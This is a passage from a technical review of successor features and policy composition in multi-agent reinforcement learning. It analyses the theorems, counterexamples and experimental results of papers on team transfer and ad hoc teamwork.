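where a ∨ b takes the higher of the two labels for each agent and a ∧ b takes the lower. A theorem by the mathematician Donald Topkis then gives the set of best joint actions a regular structure. If a and b are both best, so are a ∨ b and a ∧ b.

Zhao and Li conclude that the agents' separate choices agree with the best joint choice if the agents break ties consistently. But supermodularity alone doesn't ensure this. If 1 stands for trying to catch the prey, the prey game is supermodular for every penalty, since r + 0 is at least −p − p. But if the only stored joint policy has both agents move, neither has a reason to try to catch the prey, although catching it together is best.

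With two agents, the condition also depends on how the actions are named. In the counterexample, the starting state gives g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) = 297 + 244 = 541 and g(1, 0) + g(0, 1) = 264 + 287 = 551, so the condition fails. Swapping the names of agent 2's first two actions exchanges the two sums, and the condition holds. It holds with equality in the other two states, because the rewards there are additive. But renaming an action doesn't change the rewards, so the team still gets 268 while synchronized composition gets 287. In any state with two agents and two actions each, the condition either holds already or will hold after renaming one agent's actions.

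In their appendix, Zhao and Li limit the argument to teams whose joint value is a sum of the agents' own values. Their main statement omits this condition, which the counterexample does not meet.

### The cone of safe weights

Computing g for every joint action is expensive, so Zhao and Li also derive a test that needs only the features and the new weights. For each feature d and each pair of joint actions, they compute the gap

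Δφ_d(a, b) = φ_d(a ∨ b) + φ_d(a ∧ b) − φ_d(a) − φ_d(b)

The weights pass if Σ_d w_d Δφ_d(a, b) is at least zero for every pair. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change whether they pass, so the safe weights form a cone.

For example, two robots each choose to enter a room (1) or stay outside (0). One feature counts the boxes they lift, and lifting a box takes both robots. The other counts collisions, which happen only if both are inside. Both features are 1 when both robots enter and 0 otherwise, so each has a gap of 1 and the test becomes w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. With a reward of 3 per box, the test passes if the penalty per collision is 2 and fails if it is 4.

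The test takes very little computation, but its derivation assumes that the value of a joint action equals its immediate reward plus an amount that is the same for every joint action. This means the team's current choice must not affect its expected future reward, which is true at the last step of an episode but rarely before then.

If a designer applies the test to the counterexample without checking the assumption, every set of weights passes, including (9, 8), for which independent composition fails. This happens because the features are separate for each agent, so every gap is zero. The test can therefore help find conflicts in the immediate reward, but it does not detect stale values.

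### Is independent composition ever worse than synchronized composition?

Zhao and Li claim that, when their conditions hold, independent composition is not only safe but at least as good as synchronized composition. In the printed proof, they first argue that independent composition earns at least maxₖ Vᵏ(s), the value of the best stored policy. They then replace this maximum with the value of synchronized composition, citing the earlier proposition that synchronized composition is safe. But that proposition establishes only that synchronized composition earns *at least* the maximum, so the two bounds don't show which rule earns more.

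The claim is in fact false, and a team of one is enough to show it. An agent can stop at once and receive 11, or continue to a second state. There it can collect 10 and continue to a third state, or leave with nothing. In the third state it can collect another 10 or leave. The library has two policies, and neither stops at the beginning:

| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state | Value from the first state |
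|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue | Collect 10 | Leave | 10 |
| 2 | Continue | Leave | Collect 10 | 0 |

With one agent, independent composition is ordinary GPI. It compares 11 for stopping with 10 for continuing under policy 1, so it stops and earns 11. Synchronized composition can play only what a stored policy would play, so it continues, follows policy 1 in the second state, switches to policy 2 in the third, and earns 20.

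Both results are at least as good as the best stored policy, as the theorems require. GPI does worse because it has an extra option that looks slightly better than its forecasts for the alternative, which leave out the later switch. Two agents that each face a separate copy of this problem earn 22 under independent composition and 40 under synchronized composition. Their dynamics and rewards separate completely, and their values are supermodular in every state they can reach together, so the example meets all of Zhao and Li's conditions. Independent composition is still *safe* when the agents' problems are separate.

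### A learned selector

Most teams fall outside these safe cases. At a road junction, for instance, the traffic depends on the signals upstream. For such teams, Zhao and Li propose multi-agent universal successor feature approximators (MA-USFA), which learn to combine stored policies instead of using a fixed rule.

The method has two layers. In the lower one, each agent has a universal network of the kind that Borsa and colleagues introduced, with one additional input:

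ψᵢ(s, aᵢ | zᵢ, w₋ᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the code for agent i's own policy and w₋ᵢ lists the weights of all its teammates. A traffic signal can forecast better when its input includes its neighbours' current goal, such as shortening queues, than when its forecast relies on how they behaved on an earlier task. In large teams, the network receives a summary of the teammates' weights, such as their average, so that its input doesn't grow with the team.

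During training, the algorithm draws random tasks, some with the same weights for every agent and some with different ones. It also draws a policy code for each agent and updates the forecasts as Borsa and colleagues do. After this phase, the lower layer stays fixed.

Knowing the teammates' weights doesn't remove all uncertainty about what they will do. In the counterexample, both agents have weights (9, 8) throughout, so agent 1 could not use them to predict whether agent 2 is about to take action 0 or 1. At best, the lower layer can forecast an average over the ways teammates with those weights behave.

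The upper layer, a small trained selector that Zhao and Li call the composer, is meant to correct the remaining errors. It receives the joint state, all the agents' weights and the lower layer's values for every candidate policy, and picks one candidate for each agent. Its correction starts at zero, so the team initially acts exactly as it would under independent composition. The selector then learns from the team's rewards by temporal differences. Zhao and Li train it on tasks where the dynamics are coupled or the weights lie outside the cone. Once trained, it handles new weights without further learning.

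The counterexample illustrates what the selector has to learn. If each candidate proposes the action that its own forecasts rank highest on the new task, the candidates from policy A propose action 0 for both agents at the start, and those from policy B propose action 1. Independent composition uses policy A's forecasts because they contain the highest scores. A selector could reach the optimum of 321 by choosing policy B's forecasts for both agents at the start, even though policy B is the worse of the two policies. No agent could infer this from its own scores, but the selector can learn it from experience because it observes the team's reward.

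Zhao and Li say that MA-USFA is at least as good as either fixed rule on every objective, because it starts from independent composition and training moves it only in directions that raise the team's value. The training is meant to do this, but they don't prove that it succeeds.

Independent composition can perform far worse than the best stored policy, so starting there doesn't guarantee that the selector will end up better than synchronized composition. Temporal difference updates rely on samples and estimated values, so a single step can make the team perform worse. The same selector serves many objectives, and an update that helps with one can hurt another. Training can stall at a joint policy that no agent can improve on its own, as Bertsekas's method can. In some of Zhao and Li's tests, the trained selector performs slightly worse than one of the fixed rules.

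The design can also limit the size of the selector's corrections. In the version for traffic signals, a candidate's score is its forecast value plus a correction between −4 and 4. The selector can therefore reverse the order of two candidates only if their forecast values are less than 8 apart. A small correction keeps training stable when the forecasts are nearly right, but it may be too small to fix a badly stale value.

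## Experiments with cooperating teams

Researchers have used successor features in teams for zero-shot transfer, for faster learning of one hard task, and for credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward). Most of the experiments measure learning speed or credit assignment, so their success provides little evidence about whether a team can take on a new task without more training.

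### Catching prey under a penalty

Gupta and colleagues designed UneVEn for cases where value decomposition leads a team away from the best joint action. Its agents practise easier related tasks. They first tested it on a game in which two agents make ten joint decisions in a row, the first of which determines whether the team can earn up to 13 or only 10. After 35,000 steps, the greedy version of UneVEn reached the best return of 13, while the competing methods often reached only 10.

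The main test is a larger version of the prey game. Eight agents hunt three prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each agent sees only the 5-by-5 square around it. If at least three agents next to a prey try to catch it in the same step, the team earns a reward of 1. If only one or two try, the team receives a penalty of p. The team can earn at most 3 per episode.

The researchers ran every method six times. One comparison method, MAVEN, trains a varied set of monotone value functions so that the team explores more widely.

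| Penalty | Methods that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | VDN, QMIX, MAVEN, WQMIX, QPLEX, both versions of UneVEn |
| 0.004 | VDN, MAVEN, WQMIX, both versions of UneVEn |
| 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016 | both versions of UneVEn |

These penalties are small, but they add up early in training because nearly every attempt at a capture fails. Three agents that choose among six actions at random all try to catch the prey in only one of every 216 steps on average. Even at a penalty of 0.016, a team loses what it earns from one capture if it fails more than 60 times. The results of the uniform version of UneVEn varied a lot between runs at the highest penalty, probably because it sometimes practised tasks harder than the target.

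Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that kept the successor features and GPI but always acted on the target task. It failed at penalties of 0.012 and 0.016. The improvement therefore came from practising related tasks, and successor features helped mainly by letting the agents learn all those tasks from the same data.

The related tasks may have been unusually helpful here. Their weights came from a normal distribution around the target's weights, with a spread of 0.1 or 0.2. If the features count captures and failed attempts, as in the two-agent game, a penalty of 0.016 is so close to zero on this scale that over 40 per cent of the related tasks reward failed attempts. Agents practising those tasks have an incentive to keep trying. A target with a penalty of 1 would have far fewer related tasks that reward failed attempts, and the researchers did not train a team on such a target.

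### Battles in which losses count

Gupta and colleagues then used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of battles from *StarCraft II* in which each agent controls one unit. The usual reward depends on damage to the enemy but not on the team's own losses. The researchers added a penalty for those losses.

When the team's own units counted half as much as the enemy's in the reward, VDN and QMIX won almost every battle. UneVEn matched them but learned slightly more slowly, because it had more to learn. When both sides' units counted equally, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, WQMIX and QPLEX failed on many maps, including an eight-against-eight battle that is easy under the usual reward. The greedy version of UneVEn did better than all of them on every map tested.

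This experiment tests learning on a fixed task, not transfer. Learning successor features was worth the extra effort only when the penalty was large enough to discourage good joint actions.

### New penalties without new training

One of Gupta and colleagues' experiments tests zero-shot transfer. They trained teams for 8 million steps with a penalty of 0.004, then tested them with penalties 50 to 250 times as large. The UneVEn agents received the new weights but did not learn further.

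| Test penalty | Failed attempts per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 2.65 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.40 |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.80 |

The researchers calculated the number of failed attempts from the return by assuming that the team caught all three prey. If a prey sometimes escaped, the true number is lower. Either way, the agents became more careful as the penalty for mistakes increased, so they were using the new weights.

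VDN, MAVEN and WQMIX did badly in the same test, but they could not receive the new weights, so they kept acting as if the penalty for a failed attempt were still 0.004. A universal value function for teams would have been a more informative comparison because it also takes the weights as input.

The test also doesn't show what GPI adds, because the researchers switched it off. Each agent followed only the policy whose code matched the new task, so the result depends on how well the network generalizes across tasks. The agents would have practiced on related tasks with penalties around 0.2, but penalties near 1 must have been rare or absent. All the agents shared the same weights, so the experiment does not cover teams whose members have different goals.

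### Working out who earned the reward

Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use successor features for credit assignment. In their method, DISSC, each agent learns from its own share of the team's value:

Vᵢ = V_team − ψ₋ᵢ·w

Here ψ₋ᵢ is the part of the forecast features that the agent attributes to its teammates. The agent computes it by multiplying each entry of its forecast ψ by 1 − β, where β is a learned number between 0 and 1 for that feature. Suppose the forecast is (4, 2, 6), all weights are 1, and the values of β are 1, 0 and 0.5. The teammates' part of the value is then 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. If the team's value is 12, the agent's share is 12 − 5 = 7.

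DISSC adjusts β to increase "learnability", which compares how much an agent's share responds to its own actions with how much it responds to its teammates'. If the share typically changes by 3 when the agent acts differently and by 1 when its teammates do, the learnability is 3. A high value means the agent gets a clearer signal about its own behaviour. But the share must also be "factored", meaning that whatever raises it raises the team's value too. Otherwise, the agent could quickly learn to do something that doesn't help the team.

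Kim and colleagues tested DISSC in three environments. In a task where three predators chase one prey, DISSC learned more slowly than some competing methods. It had no clear advantage in two easy *StarCraft II* battles. In a harder battle, with two strong units against 64 weak ones, only DISSC, QMIX and WQMIX won an appreciable share of games, and DISSC learned fastest. DISSC was the only method to succeed in the two battles where the team controlled 10 units and 27 units, respectively. The researchers ran each *StarCraft II* experiment five times.

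In capture the flag, with five or seven agents on each side, DISSC clearly beat QMIX and WQMIX. Kim and colleagues think the QMIX and WQMIX teams learned to stay in their own territory, where they were less likely to be removed from play. However, a much simpler method, in which each agent learned by itself without successor features, also beat both. Some of DISSC's lead over them therefore probably comes from how it learns policies, not from its use of successor features.

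Removing β from DISSC is a better test of the idea, and it made training less stable. During training with β, learnability rose, giving a clearer signal, while factoredness fell slightly. None of these experiments tests transfer, because the weights w only help to predict one fixed team reward and the researchers never changed them to create a new task.

### Practising basic tasks, and combining policies

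Liu, Dong and colleagues combine transfer with further learning in *Efficient Exploration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transferable Successor Features* (2022). A team of agents first learns a set of basic tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of the same features. When given the weights for a target task, the team uses what it has learned to explore more efficiently, then continues to learn.

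Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed other leading methods in two environments. In one, agents work together to push boxes. The other is a predator-prey game where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. The experiments test whether agents learn faster. Agents can still correct a stored policy that is poor on the target task, so good final results don't show that the combined policies were good from the start.

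De Almeida, Alegre and Bazzan (2024) aim for zero-shot transfer in *Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement*. During training, the agents build a shared set of policies without a central learner. They then use GPI to combine these policies for any preference among the objectives, with no additional training. De Almeida and colleagues tested the method on a multi-agent version of a common benchmark and on traffic signals that had to serve both vehicles and pedestrians. They report that the agents behaved effectively for any given preference.

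This is evidence that recombining policies can work in a team. But as Zhao and Li point out, de Almeida and colleagues do not prove that the team will do at least as well as its stored policies. Sharing a library doesn't solve the problem of stale values if each agent still chooses from it separately.

### Two agents that want the same place

Zhao and Li compare the composition rules in a 5 × 5 grid world with 40-step episodes. Each agent earns reward for being near certain cells, and its weights determine which cells are worth most. If several agents try to enter the same cell, the environment blocks all but one of them with probability κ, and the team loses 2 points for each blocked agent.

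The main library holds four joint policies, each specialized for an extreme set of weights. The next table gives the average return when two agents prefer the same region. "Retrained" means a team learned the task from scratch, with the collision penalty in its reward.

| κ | Synchronized | Independent | Joint GPI | MA-USFA | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.52 | 38.77 | 32.59 | 38.44 | 37.56 |
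| 0.25 | 31.36 | 29.96 | 31.71 | 31.52 | 30.56 |
| 0.5 | 31.27 | 21.04 | 30.65 | 30.94 | 31.08 |
| 0.75 | 31.15 | 13.67 | 29.38 | 30.71 | 30.67 |
| 1 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 28.62 | 31.18 | 30.33 |

Independent composition performs best when collisions are impossible and by far the worst when they are certain. The performance of synchronized composition hardly changes, because none of the four stored joint policies sends both agents to the contested region.

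The order reverses when the agents prefer separate regions. Independent composition then earns 38.73 at κ = 0 and 38.31 at κ = 1, while synchronized composition earns about 23.4. No stored joint policy sends each agent to its own best region, so a team that switches together always leaves at least one agent outside its best region. Joint GPI earns only slightly more, 23.74 at κ = 0, because its forecasts are based on the whole team following one of the same four joint policies after the next step.

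### How much of the fall comes from stale values?

Zhao and Li present the fall from 38.77 to 7.07 as the failure that their theory predicts. But the collision penalty isn't part of the features, so even an accurate forecast omits it. The fall therefore reflects the agents' inability to represent this penalty as well as any staleness in their forecasts.

The reported collision rates suggest that the missing cost explains nearly all of the fall. At κ = 1 the rate for independent composition is 0.369. If this is the share of steps on which one of the two agents is blocked, there are about 15 collisions per episode, which cost the team 29.5 points. The same calculation for the other values of κ gives:

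| κ | Fall in return from κ = 0 | Estimated collision penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| 0.75 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| 1 | 31.7 | 29.5 |

On this reading, the agents collect almost as much from the cells as they would without collisions, so their forecasts of the *features* are nearly right. The experiment shows that independent composition can do great harm when the features leave out the loss from conflict. It is much weaker evidence about stale values. The two-stage counterexample isolates that problem better because its features express the whole reward.

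The missing cost also makes joint GPI worse. With correct values, joint GPI would perform at least as well as every stored joint policy, but when κ is 0.5 or higher, it earns less than synchronized composition.

The missing collision penalty also affects the comparison with MA-USFA. Its learned selector trains on the team's full reward, including the penalties, while the fixed rules receive no information about collisions. MA-USFA's recovery could come from a better way of combining policies, the extra information, or both. Zhao and Li could have separated these explanations by adding a collision count to the features and rerunning every rule.

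With two agents, the selector seems mainly to learn which fixed rule suits the task. Zhao and Li average its return over eight tasks, the five in the table and three with separate regions, and get 34.70. Synchronized and independent composition each average about 28, but picking the better of the two for each task would average 34.88.

MA-USFA exceeds the retrained policies, which Zhao and Li call an "oracle ceiling", in four of the five rows above, and synchronized composition exceeds them in every row except κ = 0. Retraining used 4,000 episodes per task, while MA-USFA used 8,000 for its forecasts and another 1,000 for its selector. The retrained teams had probably not found the best policies, so matching them doesn't mean that MA-USFA is close to optimal.

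### When a larger library makes the team worse

Adding a policy to the library can't lower the guarantee of synchronized composition if the values are correct. Zhao and Li added a joint policy that sends both agents to the contested region to test what happens when the values leave out collisions.

At κ = 0, adding this policy to the library raises the return of synchronized composition from 31.52 to 38.72. At κ = 1, adding it lowers the return from 31.24 to 7.08, almost the same as the 7.07 of independent composition. The library still contains a policy that earns 31.24, but the whole team switches to the new one because it has the highest forecast, which ignores collisions. Synchronized composition's steady results in the main experiment therefore depended on which policies the researchers had stored.

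The safety proof assumes correct values, so "unconditionally safe" is misleading in practice. A designer can't always know whether the features include every important penalty, and if they omit one, adding a policy that looks good can be harmful.

MA-USFA avoids this collapse, but it sometimes does worse than the fixed rules. In the library experiment, it earns 28.34 at κ = 0.5, compared with 31.27 for synchronized composition with the original four policies. In the main experiment, MA-USFA earns 30.94 in the same setting, and Zhao and Li do not explain why the two MA-USFA results differ.

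They also describe the selector as unaffected by the contents of the library. Its results and their standard deviations are the same to two decimal places for all seven libraries. This suggests that the selector chose from the same candidates each time. If so, the experiment didn't test whether it can cope with a bad addition to the library.

### Teams of up to five

The failure of independent composition becomes more severe in larger teams. These are the returns when all agents prefer the same region and κ is 1:

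| Agents | Synchronized | Independent | MA-USFA | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.24 | 7.07 | 31.18 | 30.33 |
| 3 | 42.07 | −6.52 | 42.63 | 42.22 |
| 4 | 53.43 | −21.48 | 54.52 | 53.79 |
| 5 | 47.29 | −37.00 | 66.34 | 66.11 |

With five agents, MA-USFA earns 19 points more than synchronized composition, which itself earns far more than either fixed rule. MA-USFA's lead is only about 1 point with four agents and smaller still with fewer. The lead jumps at five mostly because synchronized composition's return drops when the fifth agent joins, even though there is one more agent to collect reward.

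The set-up also changes for the team of five, which uses a library of eight policies, while teams of two to four use four. The researchers also shortened training as the teams grew, from 8,000 episodes for two agents to 4,000 for five. The stored joint policies for five agents may simply be worse or less suited to the task. The result shows that a learned selector can do much better than switching together, but it doesn't establish that the advantage grows steadily with team size.

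Every grid-world result is an average over three evaluation seeds, with 120 episodes per configuration. These seeds measure how much a trained system's results vary between sets of test episodes, but not how much they would vary if the researchers trained the system again. Zhao and Li also tried three designs for the selector and reported the best one, which slightly favours MA-USFA, though they say the three were interchangeable in this environment. Differences of less than a point between MA-USFA and another method are therefore not reliable, but the collapse of independent composition is far too large to be explained by the choice of seeds.

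### A city with 196 traffic signals

Zhao and Li's other environment is a simulated street grid based on Manhattan, with 28 × 7 intersections and one agent at each. The features are queue length, waiting time, speed and "pressure", a measure of how unevenly traffic builds up around an intersection. When a queue fills a street, it affects the intersection behind it, so each agent's results depend on its neighbours.

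In the shared-goal task, all intersections have the same weights. In the mixed-goal task, each intersection has its own weights, drawn at random from between half and one and a half times the usual values. MA-USFA's selector receives information only from neighbouring intersections, which keeps its input small.

| Task and method | Return | Completed trips | Average wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
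| Shared goal, synchronized | 1993 | 356 | 11.95 |
| Shared goal, independent | 2009 | 368 | 10.35 |
| Shared goal, MA-USFA | 2165 | 518 | 6.60 |
| Mixed goals, synchronized | 1527 | 352 | 8.50 |
| Mixed goals, independent | 1515 | 337 | 8.57 |
| Mixed goals, MA-USFA | 1650 | 483 | 5.48 |

In both tasks, MA-USFA's return is about 8 per cent higher than that of the better fixed rule. With a shared goal, 41 per cent more vehicles complete their trips than under independent composition, and the average wait falls by more than a third. The average travel time rises from 275 to 288 seconds. Zhao and Li attribute this to long trips that vehicles would not otherwise have finished, which is plausible because the average covers only completed trips.

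This test is fairer than the grid world in one respect, because the features express the entire reward. Unlike the fixed rules, the selector still learns from the team's results, but its advantage no longer depends on a penalty missing from the forecasts.

Although the signals affect one another, the performance of independent composition doesn't collapse here. It does slightly better than synchronized composition on the shared goal and slightly worse on mixed goals. If the ability to give each agent a different policy were decisive, one would expect the opposite. The differences are small, and Zhao and Li do not claim that either fixed rule is better. But the results suggest that ignoring teammates' changes may do little harm in some realistic systems, even when the conditions for doing so safely don't hold.

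The size of the library matters here too. With one, two or three stored policies, synchronized composition earns 2032 on the shared goal, more than the 1993 it earns with five in the main comparison. A team with only one stored policy just follows it, so that policy earns 2032 by itself, and adding four more made the team do worse. Unlike in the grid world, the features don't leave out a penalty, so the likely cause is errors in the learned forecasts. MA-USFA still leads by 133 points over the smaller libraries, compared with 172 over the library of five.

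Zhao and Li report no spread for the traffic results, so readers cannot tell how much those results vary between runs. They also did not retrain a team for each traffic task, so only the grid-world results support their claim that MA-USFA recovers the performance of retraining.

It is also unclear how far the traffic experiment tests transfer to new goals. Zhao and Li trained the selector for 200 episodes, which they describe as "fine-tuning", and they do not list the training weights separately from the test weights. If the two sets overlap, part of MA-USFA's lead comes from training on the test task, which the fixed rules did not have. Testing on weights held out from training would settle this.

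## New teammates and opponents

In the team experiments described so far, the designers trained every agent. But some learners have to cooperate with agents that somebody else built, or compete against agents with opposing goals. Nigam and colleagues give the example of a search-and-rescue mission in which robots from several organizations take different levels of risk.

### The reward stays the same and the dynamics change

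Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar agents. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the problem assumes that the agents have not coordinated beforehand, that the learner can't control its teammates, and that the teammates behave cooperatively.

In Nigam and colleagues' model, every teammate follows a fixed policy that the learner does not know. The policy may suit the team poorly, perhaps because the teammate trained with other partners or is a human with their own habits. The learner trains with a few source teams, then joins a new team and must do well without further learning.

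Because the teammates' policies are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its dynamics combine the environment with the teammates' behaviour:

p̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₋(b | s) × p(s′ | s, a, b)

Here *a* is the learner's action, *b* lists the teammates' actions, and π₋(b | s) is the probability that they choose *b* in state *s*. New teammates change π₋ and therefore p̃, even though the physical environment p stays the same.

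Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent has to relearn only the part that has changed. With new teammates or opponents, that part is the successor features ψ, which are much slower to learn than the weights w that change in the original setting. All the stored forecasts are out of date, and synchronized composition doesn't solve this because the learner controls only itself.

In one of Nigam and colleagues' experiments, a learner and its teammate collect red, orange and yellow objects, about five of each per episode. The teammate collects the orange and yellow ones, so the learner has learned to collect the red ones, and the team gets about 15. A new teammate collects only yellow objects. If the learner keeps collecting only red ones, the team gets about 10, but the stored forecast is still about 15.

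### Updating the forecasts first

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, Nigam, Parikh and colleagues addressed this by updating the successor features of the learner's two stored policies over 600 episodes with the new teammate before using GPI. The learner then earned more than either stored policy alone. An agent that learned from scratch needed about 2,500 episodes to overtake it, so the stored policies gave a head start of about 1,900 episodes after the 600 spent updating. With fewer updating episodes, the learner performed worse.

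The first of the workshop paper's two theorems is the usual GPI theorem, applied to forecasts the learner has updated for the new team. As printed, it limits the difference between GPI and the best stored policy to 2ε/(1 − γ) in *both* directions, where ε is the largest error in the values. That can't be right, because with exact values GPI would never improve on its library. The correct claim, given in the explanation below the theorem, is only that GPI is no worse.

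The second theorem limits how far GPI can fall short of the best policy for the new team:

Q* − Q^π ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( ε_r + 2γ·d·Ω + ε )

The term ε_r is the largest difference between the rewards the learner's actions bring with the old teammates and with the new ones. The distance d, between 0 and 1, measures the largest difference in next-state probabilities, and Ω is slightly more than the highest value the learner could achieve with the old team. Nikulski and colleagues' bound for changing physical dynamics has similar terms.

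This bound is rarely informative, because d depends on the single worst state. If moves are deterministic and the new teammate goes left in one state where the old one went right, d is 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound then allows a loss of at least 76Ω, or 76 times what the team could have earned with the old teammate. The bound is useful only when the new teammates behave almost exactly like the old ones in every state.

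### Counting only the learner's own contribution

The later method, GPAT (GPI for Ad Hoc Teaming), skips the updating period. Its stored forecasts are still based on the old teammates, but they leave out most of the reward those teammates earned.

To do this, Nigam and colleagues use difference rewards, an older technique for credit assignment. A difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent had acted differently. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes two versions. One replaces the agent's action with a fixed default action, such as doing nothing, but the choice of default can be problematic. The other, known as the aristocrat utility, averages over the actions the agent might have taken. GPAT uses this second version:

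Δr = r(s, a, b) − the average of r(s, a′, b) over the learner's possible actions a′

The teammates' actions *b* are the same in both terms. Nigam and colleagues give every action a′ the same probability in the average. In principle, the average should weight actions by the learner's own policy, but the stored policies are deterministic, so the average would equal the actual reward and Δr would always be zero.

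Suppose every object is worth 1 and the learner has four moves, one of which picks up an object. If the learner makes that move, Δr = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the teammate picks up an object and the learner could not have reached one, the team receives 1 whatever the learner does, so Δr = 0. The learner's action does not affect the average, so at any moment an action that raises Δr also raises the team's reward.

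GPAT has three steps:

1. The learner trains with each source team and stores a policy and its successor features.
2. For each source team, it records difference rewards for ten episodes and finds the weights that best predict them from the features.
3. With the new team, it applies GPI, valuing each stored policy with the weights from that policy's own source team.

The second step is only approximate, because the features count all the objects the *team* collects. The regression therefore gives each colour a weight that reflects the learner's usual share of that colour. In the example with 15 objects, the learner collected all the red objects, about a tenth of the yellow ones and almost none of the orange. If a random move would have picked up the object a quarter of the time, the weights would be about 0.75 for red and less than 0.1 for the other two. The stored policy for red objects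 then gets credit for the red objects and little else.

Nigam and colleagues say that GPAT does not guarantee improvement. Difference rewards remove much of the old teammates' reward from the forecasts, but not the teammates' effect on what happens next. For example, if an old teammate always left a certain object for the learner, the forecast still includes that object, although the new teammate may take it first. The researchers hypothesize that the remaining error will change fewer of the learner's choices.

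### Foraging, hunting and cooking

Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT in three simulated environments against three other ways of using the same training. A "robust" learner trained a single policy with all the source teams. PLASTIC, an existing method, normally identifies the kind of teammate and uses the matching stored policy, but they skipped the identification and gave it the best stored policy. MESH normally mixes the stored policies in proportions that it adjusts based on the new teammate's behavior. Here it had to use equal proportions, so the comparison probably understates how well it can perform.

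The "oracle" trained with the new teammate from the beginning. The table gives average returns over the middle half of the results, from 1,000 episodes and ten repetitions.

| Method | Foraging 1 | Foraging 2 | Foraging 3 | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 8.09 | 8.08 | 8.09 | 2.55 | 608 |
| GPAT | 7.76 | 7.64 | 5.64 | 2.20 | 218 |
| Robust | 6.00 | 6.59 | 6.57 | 2.08 | 33 |
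| Best stored policy (PLASTIC) | 6.44 | 6.24 | 6.24 | 2.10 | 10 |
| Equal mixture (MESH) | 4.65 | 5.49 | 5.93 | 1.57 | 0 |

Foraging is the object-collecting task on an 8-by-8 grid. Its three versions differ in how well the stored policies suit the new teammate. In the first, each stored policy collects two colours, one of which the new teammate neglects. In the second, each collects a single colour that the new teammate neglects. GPAT reaches about 95 per cent of the oracle's return in both because it can switch between policies during an episode, while the best single stored policy reaches less than 80 per cent.

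In the third version, the learner needs to collect yellow objects, but its stored policies collect red and orange ones. GPAT earns 5.64, less than the 6.24 earned by the best policy in its library, so the missing guarantee matters in practice.

In the predator-prey game, three predators hunt four prey, some of which take two predators to capture. Each stored policy targets two prey, and with the new teammates, the learner needs one target from each policy. GPAT outperforms the best stored policy by only about 5 per cent.

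Overcooked is a cooking game in which two agents make tomato and onion soup. One stored policy adds the tomatoes and the other adds the onions, but the new teammate prefers to handle the dishes, so the learner must add both. GPAT's return is over six times that of any other method that has not trained with the new teammate, but only 36 per cent of the oracle's. Each finished soup brings 34 points, so GPAT's team delivers at most six soups per episode, while the oracle's could deliver up to 17. The robust learner had practised adding both ingredients but rarely added either with the new teammate, which suggests that it had overfitted to its training partners.

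Nigam and colleagues also tested GPAT on two small wheeled robots in a 12-by-12-foot area with motion-capture cameras. The learner collected the red and orange objects and its teammate collected the yellow ones, as intended. The test shows that the method can run on real robots, but not how reliably it works.

### What the difference rewards add

The researchers repeated the foraging experiments with two variants. One applied GPI to the ordinary team reward. The other trained a separate network to predict the discounted sum of difference rewards, which took 2,500 episodes instead of ten.

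| Version | Foraging 1 | Foraging 2 | Foraging 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI with the team reward | 7.07 | 6.63 | 6.21 |
| GPAT | 7.76 | 7.64 | 5.64 |
| GPAT with a separate network | 7.27 | 7.49 | 6.28 |

In the first two versions, GPI with the team reward already beats the best stored policy, and using difference rewards improves performance by at least as much again. One state from the second version shows why. The red objects are gone, the new teammate is collecting yellow ones, and the learner should switch to orange. With the team reward, the learner's normalized values are 0.72 for the red policy and 0.32 for the orange one. The red policy's value is too high because it is calculated as if the teammate will collect everything left. With difference rewards, the values are 0.30 and 0.56, so the learner switches. In another state, difference rewards reduce the average error in the learner's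 values from 32 to 18 per cent.

In the third version, difference rewards make the learner worse. Nigam and colleagues suggest that the separate network does better there because its policy is noisier, which helps when no stored skill is useful. Another possible explanation lies in the weights. Both source teammates collected yellow objects, so the regression gives yellow very little weight in both teams. GPAT therefore acts as if a teammate will collect yellow objects, although that is now the learner's job. With the ordinary team reward, a yellow object still counts as 1. If this explanation is right, difference rewards help when the learner's old role is still useful and hurt when it has to take over an old teammate's role.

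All these teammates had clear preferences that the researchers chose, and they never changed their behaviour in response to the learner. Human partners would probably adapt.

### Forecasts that take the teammates as an input

Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, proposes an extension based on universal successor features. The learner would train one network

ψ(s, a, z)

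where *z* is a code for the *teammates'* policies. Given the right code, the forecast would describe the new team, and GPI could regain its guarantee apart from errors in the network. Unlike MA-USFA, which receives its teammates' task weights, an ad hoc learner would have to infer *z* by watching its teammates, so the method would no longer be zero-shot in the sense that GPAT is. Nigam reports no experiments with it yet.

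The proposed rule takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·w over all codes *z*. This makes sense in ordinary GPI, where *z* stands for the learner's own policies, because the learner can choose among them, but it can't choose its teammates. In the earlier example of two robots that must leave by different doors, the rule would value the left door as if the teammate were going right and the right door as if the teammate were going left. Both doors would be worth 2, so the learner would have no reason to prefer either. It should instead fix *z* at the inferred code and take the maximum only over its own policies. If it infers that the teammate is going left, it goes right.

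### Opponents that take turns

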